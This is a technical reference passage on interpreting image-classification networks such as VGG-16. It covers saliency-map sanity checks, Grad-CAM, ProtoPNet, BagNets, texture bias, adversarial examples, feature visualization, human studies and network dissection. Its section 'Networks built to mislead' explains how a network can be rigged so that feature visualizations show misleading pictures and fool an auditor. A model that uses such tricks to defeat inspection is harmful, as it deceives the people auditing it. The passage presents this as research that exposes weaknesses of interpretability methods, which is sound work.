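*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the test proves, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a method that reflects the network's computation and one that only traces outlines may highlight the same pixels. The paper's experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It passed the test, as did the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

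*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes scrambling a network from the last layer down. If only the last layers are random, the earlier ones still respond to fur and faces, so a map that draws on them should stay similar. The test is also too easy to pass, because a method that produced new random dots every time would pass it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

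Researchers still use the weight-scrambling test, within its known limits. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling the weights of its image classifier changed the maps a great deal. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles the three fully connected layers of VGG-16, but uses the test only to supplement other measures because of its known problems.

### What people learn from a heat map

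Heat maps have helped people find faults in networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 further to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82 per cent right on a more general test. Grad-CAM showed that it was using faces and hairstyles to tell them apart. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy on the general test rose to 90 per cent.

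This is better evidence than a map that merely looks right, because it led to a prediction that came true. But the map only marked the face, and the researchers had to guess that the network was using the face to judge the person's sex.

Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which one each map depicted. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing. In another test, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, it scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

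The second result is odd, given how little guided backpropagation depends on the weights. Perhaps its maps still depend on the network's architecture, and VGG's architecture produces tidier ones. If so, the workers preferred the right network for a reason that had little to do with what it had learned. Neither test asked people to predict a network's answer to a new photograph, which would better measure whether they understood the network.

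In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't notice the problem.

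The complaint about identical maps applies less to Grad-CAM, which did separate the cat from the dog. But another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues supports Rudin's main point. They altered a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat so slightly that people would not notice, and VGG-16 then labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, although the network now gave that class a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, but someone who saw only the map would not know that the network had misclassified the photograph.

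### Networks built to be readable

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. She therefore prefers models that people can read from the start. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her examples include COMPAS, a commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet three simple rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

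Rudin's evidence from COMPAS doesn't carry over to photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, unlike an item in the courts' data such as age. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to extend Rudin's approach to images in *This Looks Like That*, which she co-wrote. They tested their network, ProtoPNet, on photographs of 200 bird species.

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of a network such as VGG-16 and replaces the rest. The convolutional layers, with two small ones added, turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of numbers that serves as a code for that part of the picture. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are codes taken from patches of training photographs. It compares each prototype with all 49 codes and turns the smallest distance, d, into a similarity score:

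```
similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))
```

The small constant ε keeps the similarity score finite when the match is perfect. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. A user can compare the matching patches and see how much each contributed to the species' score.

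Training first adjusts the prototypes by gradient descent. Extra terms in the loss pull them towards patches of their own species and away from patches of others. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest code from a training photograph of its species, so there is a real picture to show. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the sum.

Using prototypes to make VGG more readable did not reduce its accuracy on this task. ProtoPNet built on VGG-16 identified 76.1 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 74.6 per cent for an ordinary VGG-16 trained on the same pictures. With VGG-19, it scored 78.0 per cent against 75.1. But on two ResNets, it scored 3.1 and 3.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary versions. The best single ProtoPNet scored 80.2 per cent, below the ordinary ResNet-34 at 82.3. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but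 gave users three times as many prototypes to examine.

ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful in that the similarities determine its answer, but it is less clear that people understand the similarities. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, object that two images can have similar codes without sharing anything a person would recognize. A user who sees two matching heads may assume that the beak made them similar, when the cause was the colour or the blurred leaves in the background. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) is a follow-up that explains the prototypes themselves.

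The patches are also misleading about location. With VGG-16 as the base, each code depends on a square more than 196 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the photograph, even when the program displays only the bird's head. ProtoPNet makes the last step of the decision readable, but all 13 convolutional layers before it remain as hard to interpret as they were.

### Whether VGG adds up small patches

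Brendel and Bethge designed a different kind of readable network, the BagNet, which led them to a possible summary of what VGG does. A BagNet calculates how strongly each small patch of a photograph suggests each of the 1,000 classes, then averages these results over the whole photograph. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, much as someone might guess the topic of an article by counting its words without regard to their order.

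The class score is an average over patches, so each patch's contribution is known and the heat map is exact. Nothing outside the window can affect that contribution. With a window 33 pixels wide, the right class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of photographs, compared with 89.1 per cent for Selvaraju and colleagues' copy of VGG-16. A window of 17 pixels was enough to match AlexNet.

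The most influential patches show how the BagNets classify images without seeing the whole object. They recognize a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a green background, because people in the training photographs are holding up their catch. They recognize a groom by the place where his suit meets his neck. Both a BagNet and VGG-16 misclassified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple. The BagNet's heat map highlighted slices of green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's when seen alone.

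A shared mistake doesn't show that VGG-16 works in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge ran several tests. The simplest measured the correlation between the two networks' class scores, which was 0.70 for a window of 9 pixels, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. Even a correlation of 0.88 leaves about 23 per cent of the variation in VGG-16's scores unexplained, and two networks can give similar scores for different reasons.

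They next scrambled the photographs with a program that keeps local textures but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognize. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because the program matches Gram matrices, the same summaries of network activations that style transfer uses, and so preserves the kind of information that a network like VGG computes. But the result shows that VGG-16 can still classify most of the photographs correctly without the overall arrangement.

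Another test examined whether separate parts of the image affect each other. In a BagNet, a picture of five loose wheels would be better evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle, because each wheel adds its own evidence whether or not there is a frame. Brendel and Bethge covered patches one at a time and added up the drops in the class score, then covered the same patches all at once. If the parts don't interact, the sum of the separate drops should equal the drop from covering them together. For VGG-16, the two agreed closely once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

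Finally, they used heat maps to choose 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13 per cent of the photograph, and covered them. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to its original answer. The lower the probability, the more the network's answer depended on the patches chosen with the map.

| Network tested | Gradient map of that network | DeepLIFT map of that network | Map from a BagNet with a 17-pixel window |
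|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.528 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image, was the best of the four conventional methods tested. The BagNet's map did slightly better, although it came from a different network and used no information about VGG-16. The plain gradient did worst of the four on VGG-16, even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test on Inception v3. A method can therefore depend on the weights and still be poor at finding the parts that matter.

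Roughly, VGG-16 adds up evidence from many small patches, and their arrangement has little effect on the result. This description fits the newer networks in the table less well, because covering small patches disrupted them less. It also leaves out a lot, including how the network gets evidence from each patch. A BagNet uses a deep network for that step, and nobody has written down that network's rules either.

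### Texture and shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reached a related conclusion using images whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer to give a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat, but ResNet-50 classified the image as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9 per cent. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

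A network that adds up evidence from small patches would make the same mistake, because nearly every patch of the picture shows elephant skin and only the arrangement of the patches shows a cat. But local evidence can include shape as well as texture. The BagNets, for example, rely on a flamingo's beak, which is a shape small enough to fit inside their window. Brendel and Bethge's results suggest that VGG-16 makes little use of large-scale structure, but it may still use small shapes.

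The preference for texture does not come from the architecture alone. Geirhos and Michaelis used style transfer to change the textures in ImageNet photographs, so that texture was no longer a reliable clue. The same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on these pictures, learned to rely on shape instead. This fits Brendel and Bethge's view that networks rely on local details because those are enough to do well on ImageNet.

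Research on the bias continued with *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to encourage networks to use shape by changing the pooling step instead of the photographs.

### Patterns people cannot see

Some of the clues that networks use may be invisible to people. The photograph that VGG-16 mistook for an airliner is an *adversarial example*, an image altered, usually very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. The gradients used for heat maps also show how to make one. Suppose the gradient of the "airliner" score has an average size of 0.0001 across VGG-16's 150,528 input numbers. Changing every number by one brightness level out of 256, in whichever direction raises the score, adds about 15 to it, as long as the linear formula holds. If the other classes' scores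 stay the same, the softmax then makes "airliner" about three million times more probable relative to them.

This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why the network has such gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the alterations contain patterns that help to predict the label in ordinary photographs. People can't see these patterns, but ordinary training doesn't make a network favour the clues that people can see. Many researchers had previously regarded such gradients as a defect.

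To test this, they altered photographs so that a trained network gave the wrong answer, and used that wrong answer as the label. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The visible dog could only have misled it, so it must have learned something about cats from the alterations. In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures. A network trained in the usual way on the resulting pictures was harder to fool.

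According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups set out to challenge these findings in the online journal Distill, but ended up reproducing and extending them. Researchers still dispute whether the patterns deserve to be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a pattern is truly useful only if it also helps networks trained by other methods, which Ilyas and colleagues did not test. The patterns may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. They did well above chance on most of the images, without a heat map.

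Adversarial images can also work by disrupting features that people recognize. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, traced how a network mistook an altered panda for a monkey. A unit that normally responds to a panda's ears did not respond, and the network then failed to detect the panda's face. It also detected a monkey's face in the top right corner of the picture, where a person would not see one. This explains the mistake in terms of ears and faces, which a heat map of the pixels would not have done, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

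*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples result from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units. A change that affects one feature can then disturb others that share its units. If this is right, patterns in the photographs are not the only cause of the weakness.

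## Pictures of what a hidden unit responds to

A heat map can mark a dog's ear, but it can't show whether the network responded to the ear's shape, its fur or its edge against the background. *Feature visualization* is a way to investigate what a single unit responds to. A program adjusts an image until the unit responds strongly, and a person then looks at the image to work out what the unit detects.

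### Making an image for one unit

Training keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, and it moves them in the direction that raises the activation. The edge filter from the start of this reference, with a bias of −4, is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose that pixels range from 0 to 9 and the starting patch is random:

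```
    start         gradient      after 1 step    after 4 steps
  5   5   4      1   0  -1       6   5   3        9   5   0
  6   5   4      1   0  -1       7   5   3        9   5   0
  5   4   3      1   0  -1       6   4   2        9   4   0

activation:  1                       7                23
```

The gradient for each pixel is the filter's weight at that position, so each step brightens the left column and darkens the right one. The result is a sharp vertical edge. The middle column keeps its random values because the filter's weights there are zero. If the patch had started evenly bright, the rectifier's output and the gradient would both have been zero, and the image would never have changed.

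For a unit deeper in the network, the gradient has to come from backpropagation, and it changes as the image changes. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for VGG-19. Its program picks one of the 512 units in block4_conv1, the first layer of the fourth block, and starts from an image of random pixels. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the image through the network as far as block4_conv1.
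2. Average the chosen unit's activations over all positions. An image 256 pixels wide gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them.
3. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to every pixel.
4. Divide the gradient by its standard deviation, which keeps the steps at a similar size.
5. Add 0.1 times the result to the image, and cut off any pixel value that leaves the allowed range.

Ten rounds are enough to produce a visible pattern, and the program takes about a minute on a laptop. For one unit, the post compares the result with the picture in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images. The two are not identical but clearly show the same pattern, which is a good sign that the program works. The similarity is weaker evidence about what the unit detects, because both pictures come from much the same method.

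### Why the pictures need smoothing

The plain method often gives a much worse result. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied it to GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization*, it produced images full of fine noise, to which the units nevertheless responded strongly. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples. Pooling probably contributes, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest activation in each square, so neighbouring pixels change unevenly. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise.

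One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a penalty with an adjustable exponent, β. For a single row of pixels, the penalty is the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β. If β is 1, a jump from 0 to 8 adds 8 to the penalty, and so does a gradual rise in four steps of 2. If β is 2, the jump adds 64 and the gradual rise only 16. The higher exponent removed isolated bright spots but also blurred the pictures, because it penalizes real edges as well as noise.

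Another remedy is to shift the image at random before each step. Noise that depends on exact pixel alignment then loses its effect, but a feature such as an eye is still recognisable after moving a few pixels. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, turned them by up to 5 degrees and resized them by up to 5 per cent. They also represented the image as a sum of waves and adjusted those waves instead of individual pixels, with scaling that made fine detail build up more slowly.

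The strongest remedy is a learned image prior, such as a second network, called a generator, that produces realistic images. The program searches only among the images the generator can produce. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generator.

All these remedies push the pictures towards what people find natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of images made from AlexNet's activations with different amounts of smoothing, and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred some smoothing for every layer tested, and a lot for the deepest. The study did not test which image was more faithful to the network.

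*Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems with the same title as Olah and colleagues' article, argues that intelligible pictures can't count as evidence that the units are intelligible, because researchers keep changes to the method that make the pictures more intelligible. The essay compares this to trying different statistical analyses until a result looks significant. It accepts the pictures as a way to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not as a test of those hypotheses.

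According to the essay, the fine patterns may be meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that networks can learn useful things from patterns people can't see, so smoothing may remove part of what a unit detects.

### From early layers to late ones

Mahendran and Vedaldi made pictures of what units throughout VGG-16 respond to, using the first few units of each layer instead of choosing attractive ones. The patterns grow more complex with depth, but more gradually than in AlexNet, which has fewer layers. Units in conv5_2 and conv5_3 produce much more complex patterns than units in the layers just before them. Some patterns suggest objects or parts of objects, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found most of the patterns hard to interpret.

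Pictures for units in the last layer are easier to label, because each unit stands for a known class. VGG-16's picture for a bird class shows the texture of feathers, and its picture for "tree frog" shows rough skin. Parts of each animal are recognizable but jumbled.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used a related method, *inversion*, to find out how much of a photograph survives at each layer. They recorded all of a layer's activations for the photograph, started again from random noise, and adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The program minimizes this distance, together with a smoothness penalty:

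```
distance = sum of (new activation - recorded activation)²
           ÷ sum of (recorded activation)²
```

Reconstructing a photograph of a red fox from the first few layers of VGG-16 produced an almost exact copy. The later convolutional layers produced increasingly fuzzy images that still showed the details of that particular fox. The fully connected layers produced fox parts similar to those in the photograph, but rearranged. Even the 1,000 class scores retained some details of the original picture.

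Repeating the process from different noise shows what a layer discards, because anything that varies between the results has little effect on the layer's activations. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the reconstructions from conv5_2 differed slightly in the position of the bird's legs. Those from the second fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes. This fits Brendel and Bethge's finding that VGG-16 can classify most photographs even when their overall arrangement is lost.

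Inversion shows what information is present in a layer, but not whether later layers use it. The fox's exact outline could survive as far as conv5_3 without affecting the label. (Researchers can apply the same procedure to a recording instead of a photograph, and then listen to the result.)

The other close relative is DeepDream, known for its hallucinatory pictures. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) started from a photograph instead of noise and strengthened whatever a chosen layer already detected in it. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it look more like one. One way to do this is to maximize the sum of the layer's squared activations. The gradient of a square is twice the activation, so a unit with an activation of 5 is pushed five times as hard as a unit with an activation of 1, and the strongest responses grow fastest.

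Early layers added strokes and simple ornaments to the photographs, while later ones added whole objects, such as towers on horizons and birds and insects among leaves. One network produced mostly animals because its training photographs were mostly of animals, so the pictures depend on the training data as well as the original photograph.

Such pictures can expose a fault. When Mordvintsev and colleagues made pictures for the class "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that perhaps none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. As with VGG-16's mousetrap and mouse, the picture is a reason to test the network on photographs of dumbbells alone, but it doesn't establish how much the arm affects the label.

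### Real photographs as an alternative

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues argued that optimized pictures have an advantage because they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, for example, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, while an optimized picture might show only the eyes.

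But a single synthetic picture can mislead. One of GoogLeNet's units gave a picture that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them as measured by their Gram matrices. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that most activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to the fur.

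Here the idea came from the synthetic pictures, and the photographs were a check on it. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture shows what a unit detects, it should help people predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The 18 images were synthetic pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method in one condition and real photographs in another.

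In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with photographs, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any images, they were right close to 50 per cent of the time, the score for guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 91 per cent with photographs. Those familiar with convolutional networks did no better than the others.

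The synthetic pictures were clearly useful, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, were better. One could object that matching a photograph with another photograph is easier. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how networks respond to natural images.

This test can't show whether people have found the cause of a response. Someone who thinks an eye-detecting unit responds to whole faces will usually still pick the right photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a harder task, again with GoogLeNet, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. The patch was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants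 had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

Fifty people took the test with each kind of image. They scored 67 per cent with synthetic pictures, about the same with photographs, and 60 per cent with no images. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63 per cent by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. The square was too large to test whether people knew exactly which detail mattered, but the results showed no sign of the advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed for synthetic pictures.

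Larger and newer networks are not easier to interpret in this way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski and colleagues' task on nine networks, not including VGG. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. They scored no higher for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet, and slightly lower for the most recent ones.

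Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network that had both. They helped more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with the ordinary version. This fits the idea that adversarial examples and the noise in synthetic pictures have a common source.

These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme photographs, with activations near the top and bottom 1 per cent. Scores fell steeply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. Knowing a unit's strongest responses therefore doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour on more ordinary photographs, which make up most of what a network processes.

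Such tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000, and they published their data so that others could develop an automatic measure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several measures that estimate how clear people would find a unit's example images, and whether the images seem to show one thing or several. In the paper's comparison with people's judgements, the measures were often more reliable than individual participants.

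Common networks differ strongly on these measures, with vision transformers and the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scoring lower. Zimmermann and colleagues had found only small differences, and the small, old GoogLeNet did as well as any other network. The two studies measure slightly different things, since a set of images can look clear without helping anyone predict a unit's response. An automatic score makes it practical to train networks for readability. In the SemanticLens experiments, a penalty that encourages sparse activations, with most units inactive at any time, improved the scores overall.

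### Better pictures, including for VGG-16

The synthetic pictures may have done badly only because they were not good enough. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, blame the pictures' lack of realism and the habit of using them without other methods. They point out that Olah and colleagues' method works on networks such as VGG but gives noisy, unreadable pictures for newer ones.

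MACO, a method for making these pictures, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the strengths at their average values in real photographs and adjusts only the phases. The program can't fill the picture with fine noise, because the fine waves never get stronger. MACO also needs no second network to make the picture look natural.

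Fel and colleagues gave the covered-patch task to 174 people, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People predicted the responses significantly better with MACO's pictures than with pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method, which did not help significantly more than no pictures. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which did not differ significantly from each other.

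This is the most direct evidence on VGG, and it suggests that some of the earlier poor results were due to the method. However, the experiment tested only output units, each of which stands for a class. Hidden units have no such label, so the result may not apply to them. The experiment also didn't compare MACO with real photographs, which had worked better than synthetic pictures in Borowski and colleagues' test. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a fault in a network may require an unnatural picture.

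### Networks built to mislead

A picture can be clear, realistic and still wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered GoogLeNet so that its pictures had nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They relied on the fact that synthetic pictures are easy to tell from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished image. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for anything else, and wired it to two existing units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts, and k is a large number such as 100:

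```
B = max(0, D - k × E)
C = max(0, F - k × (1 - E))
A = B + C
```

For a photograph of a feather, F might be 8 and D 0. E is 1, which makes B 0 and C 8, so the new unit A outputs 8, the same as F. During feature visualization E is 0, which switches off C and leaves A equal to D, so the program follows the gradient towards a doughnut. Anyone who saw only the resulting picture would conclude that A detects doughnuts, even though it responds to feathers in photographs.

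Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and could even make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relied on feature visualization. There is no reason to think that VGG contains such a trick, since ordinary training doesn't optimize a network to produce misleading pictures.

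They therefore also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a picture made for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate mostly the same units in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat. They scored the similarity of these activations so that two photographs of the same class got 1 and photographs of different classes got 0. The synthetic pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network and became more similar to photographs of their class only in the last third.

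The pictures have strange colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects, should have responded similarly to pictures and photographs. They tested only pictures made for the last layer, and pictures for earlier units might do better. Still, a picture can activate the right class even though the network processes it differently from a photograph.

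They also proved that no method of this kind can come with a general guarantee. Feature visualization finds where a unit's response is highest, or lowest, and many different functions share the same extremes. For example, suppose that x lies between 0 and 1:

```
f(x) = x
g(x) = max(0, 10x - 9)
```

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is 0. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell which function they had. Geirhos and colleagues showed that the same holds for neural networks in general, even if one only wants to know whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which the pictures helped people. It helps explain why the pictures were of so little use with less extreme photographs.

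Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They say it should always be combined with other evidence, such as real photographs. Olah and colleagues did something close to this with the dog-fur unit.

### How much people contribute

Feature visualization produces only pixels, and a person has to supply a word such as "fur" or "wheel". People do this so easily that they may not notice how much they are adding. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and could not explain how the participants had done it. Some participants said that their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide. They may have been matching colours and textures without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

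A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that image networks seem easy to interpret mostly because people are so good at interpreting pictures, and wondered about optimizing text in the same way. The post's author agreed and asked how much of the success comes from humans "doing the hard work". If much of it does, people may struggle to interpret more advanced networks, whose features may have little in common with human vision.

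## Naming hidden units and testing them by removal

A person who writes "fur" under a unit's pictures is guessing, though the guess may be right. *Network dissection* replaces this guess with a measurement. A program compares where the unit responds strongly in photographs with where labelled things appear, and names the unit after the closest match. Researchers can then switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at the tasks the name suggests.

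### Measuring the overlap

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, needed photographs with labels for individual pixels, so they merged several existing collections into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The program does the following for each unit:

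1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Stretch each map to the size of the photograph and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the marked region and the labelled region, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. The result is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
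5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

Here is a made-up example with 16 positions and a threshold of 5:

```
 activations      above 5       "airplane"
 0  1  0  0       .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .
 0  7  9  1       .  #  #  .    .  #  #  #
 0  6  8  2       .  #  #  .    .  .  #  #
 0  0  1  0       .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .
```

The unit marks 4 positions and the airplane covers 5. They share 3, and 6 positions are in at least one of the two regions, so the IoU is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The program adds up the counts over all photographs before dividing. If the unit also marks 2 positions in a second photograph, which has no airplane, the IoU falls to 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375.

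A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when only 8 per cent of each overlaps the other. It is still well above chance, because a region that covers a random 0.5 per cent of the pixels would average less than 0.005 for any concept. Concepts that cover few pixels also can't score high. If airplanes cover 0.1 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marks all of those pixels scores at most 0.2, because its region is five times as large as the area the airplanes cover. Zhou and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not how the networks ranked.

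The program can only choose from the concepts in Broden, so a unit that responds to anything else gets a poor label or none. It labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted the program's labels 71 per cent of the time and other people's labels 91 per cent of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

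### Whether single units are special

A layer could store its information in combinations of units, in which case naming single units would make little sense. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the originals. The mixing loses no information, because a matching change to the next layer's weights would undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. But the mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original units.

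Single units are therefore easier to name than arbitrary combinations. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues call this a hint that networks "may not be completely opaque black boxes", in the loose sense of the term. The experiment also shows that a network can be just as accurate with units that are much harder to name.

In the comparison between networks, VGG's last convolutional layer matched more concepts than those of AlexNet and GoogLeNet and fewer than those of ResNet and DenseNet, but it matched the most relative to its number of units. Networks trained to classify scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Further training can change a unit's label. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls.

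### A VGG-16 trained on scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the units in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. The network had learned from 1.8 million photographs to tell apart 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, runways and ski resorts. It classified 53.3 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27 per cent for guessing.

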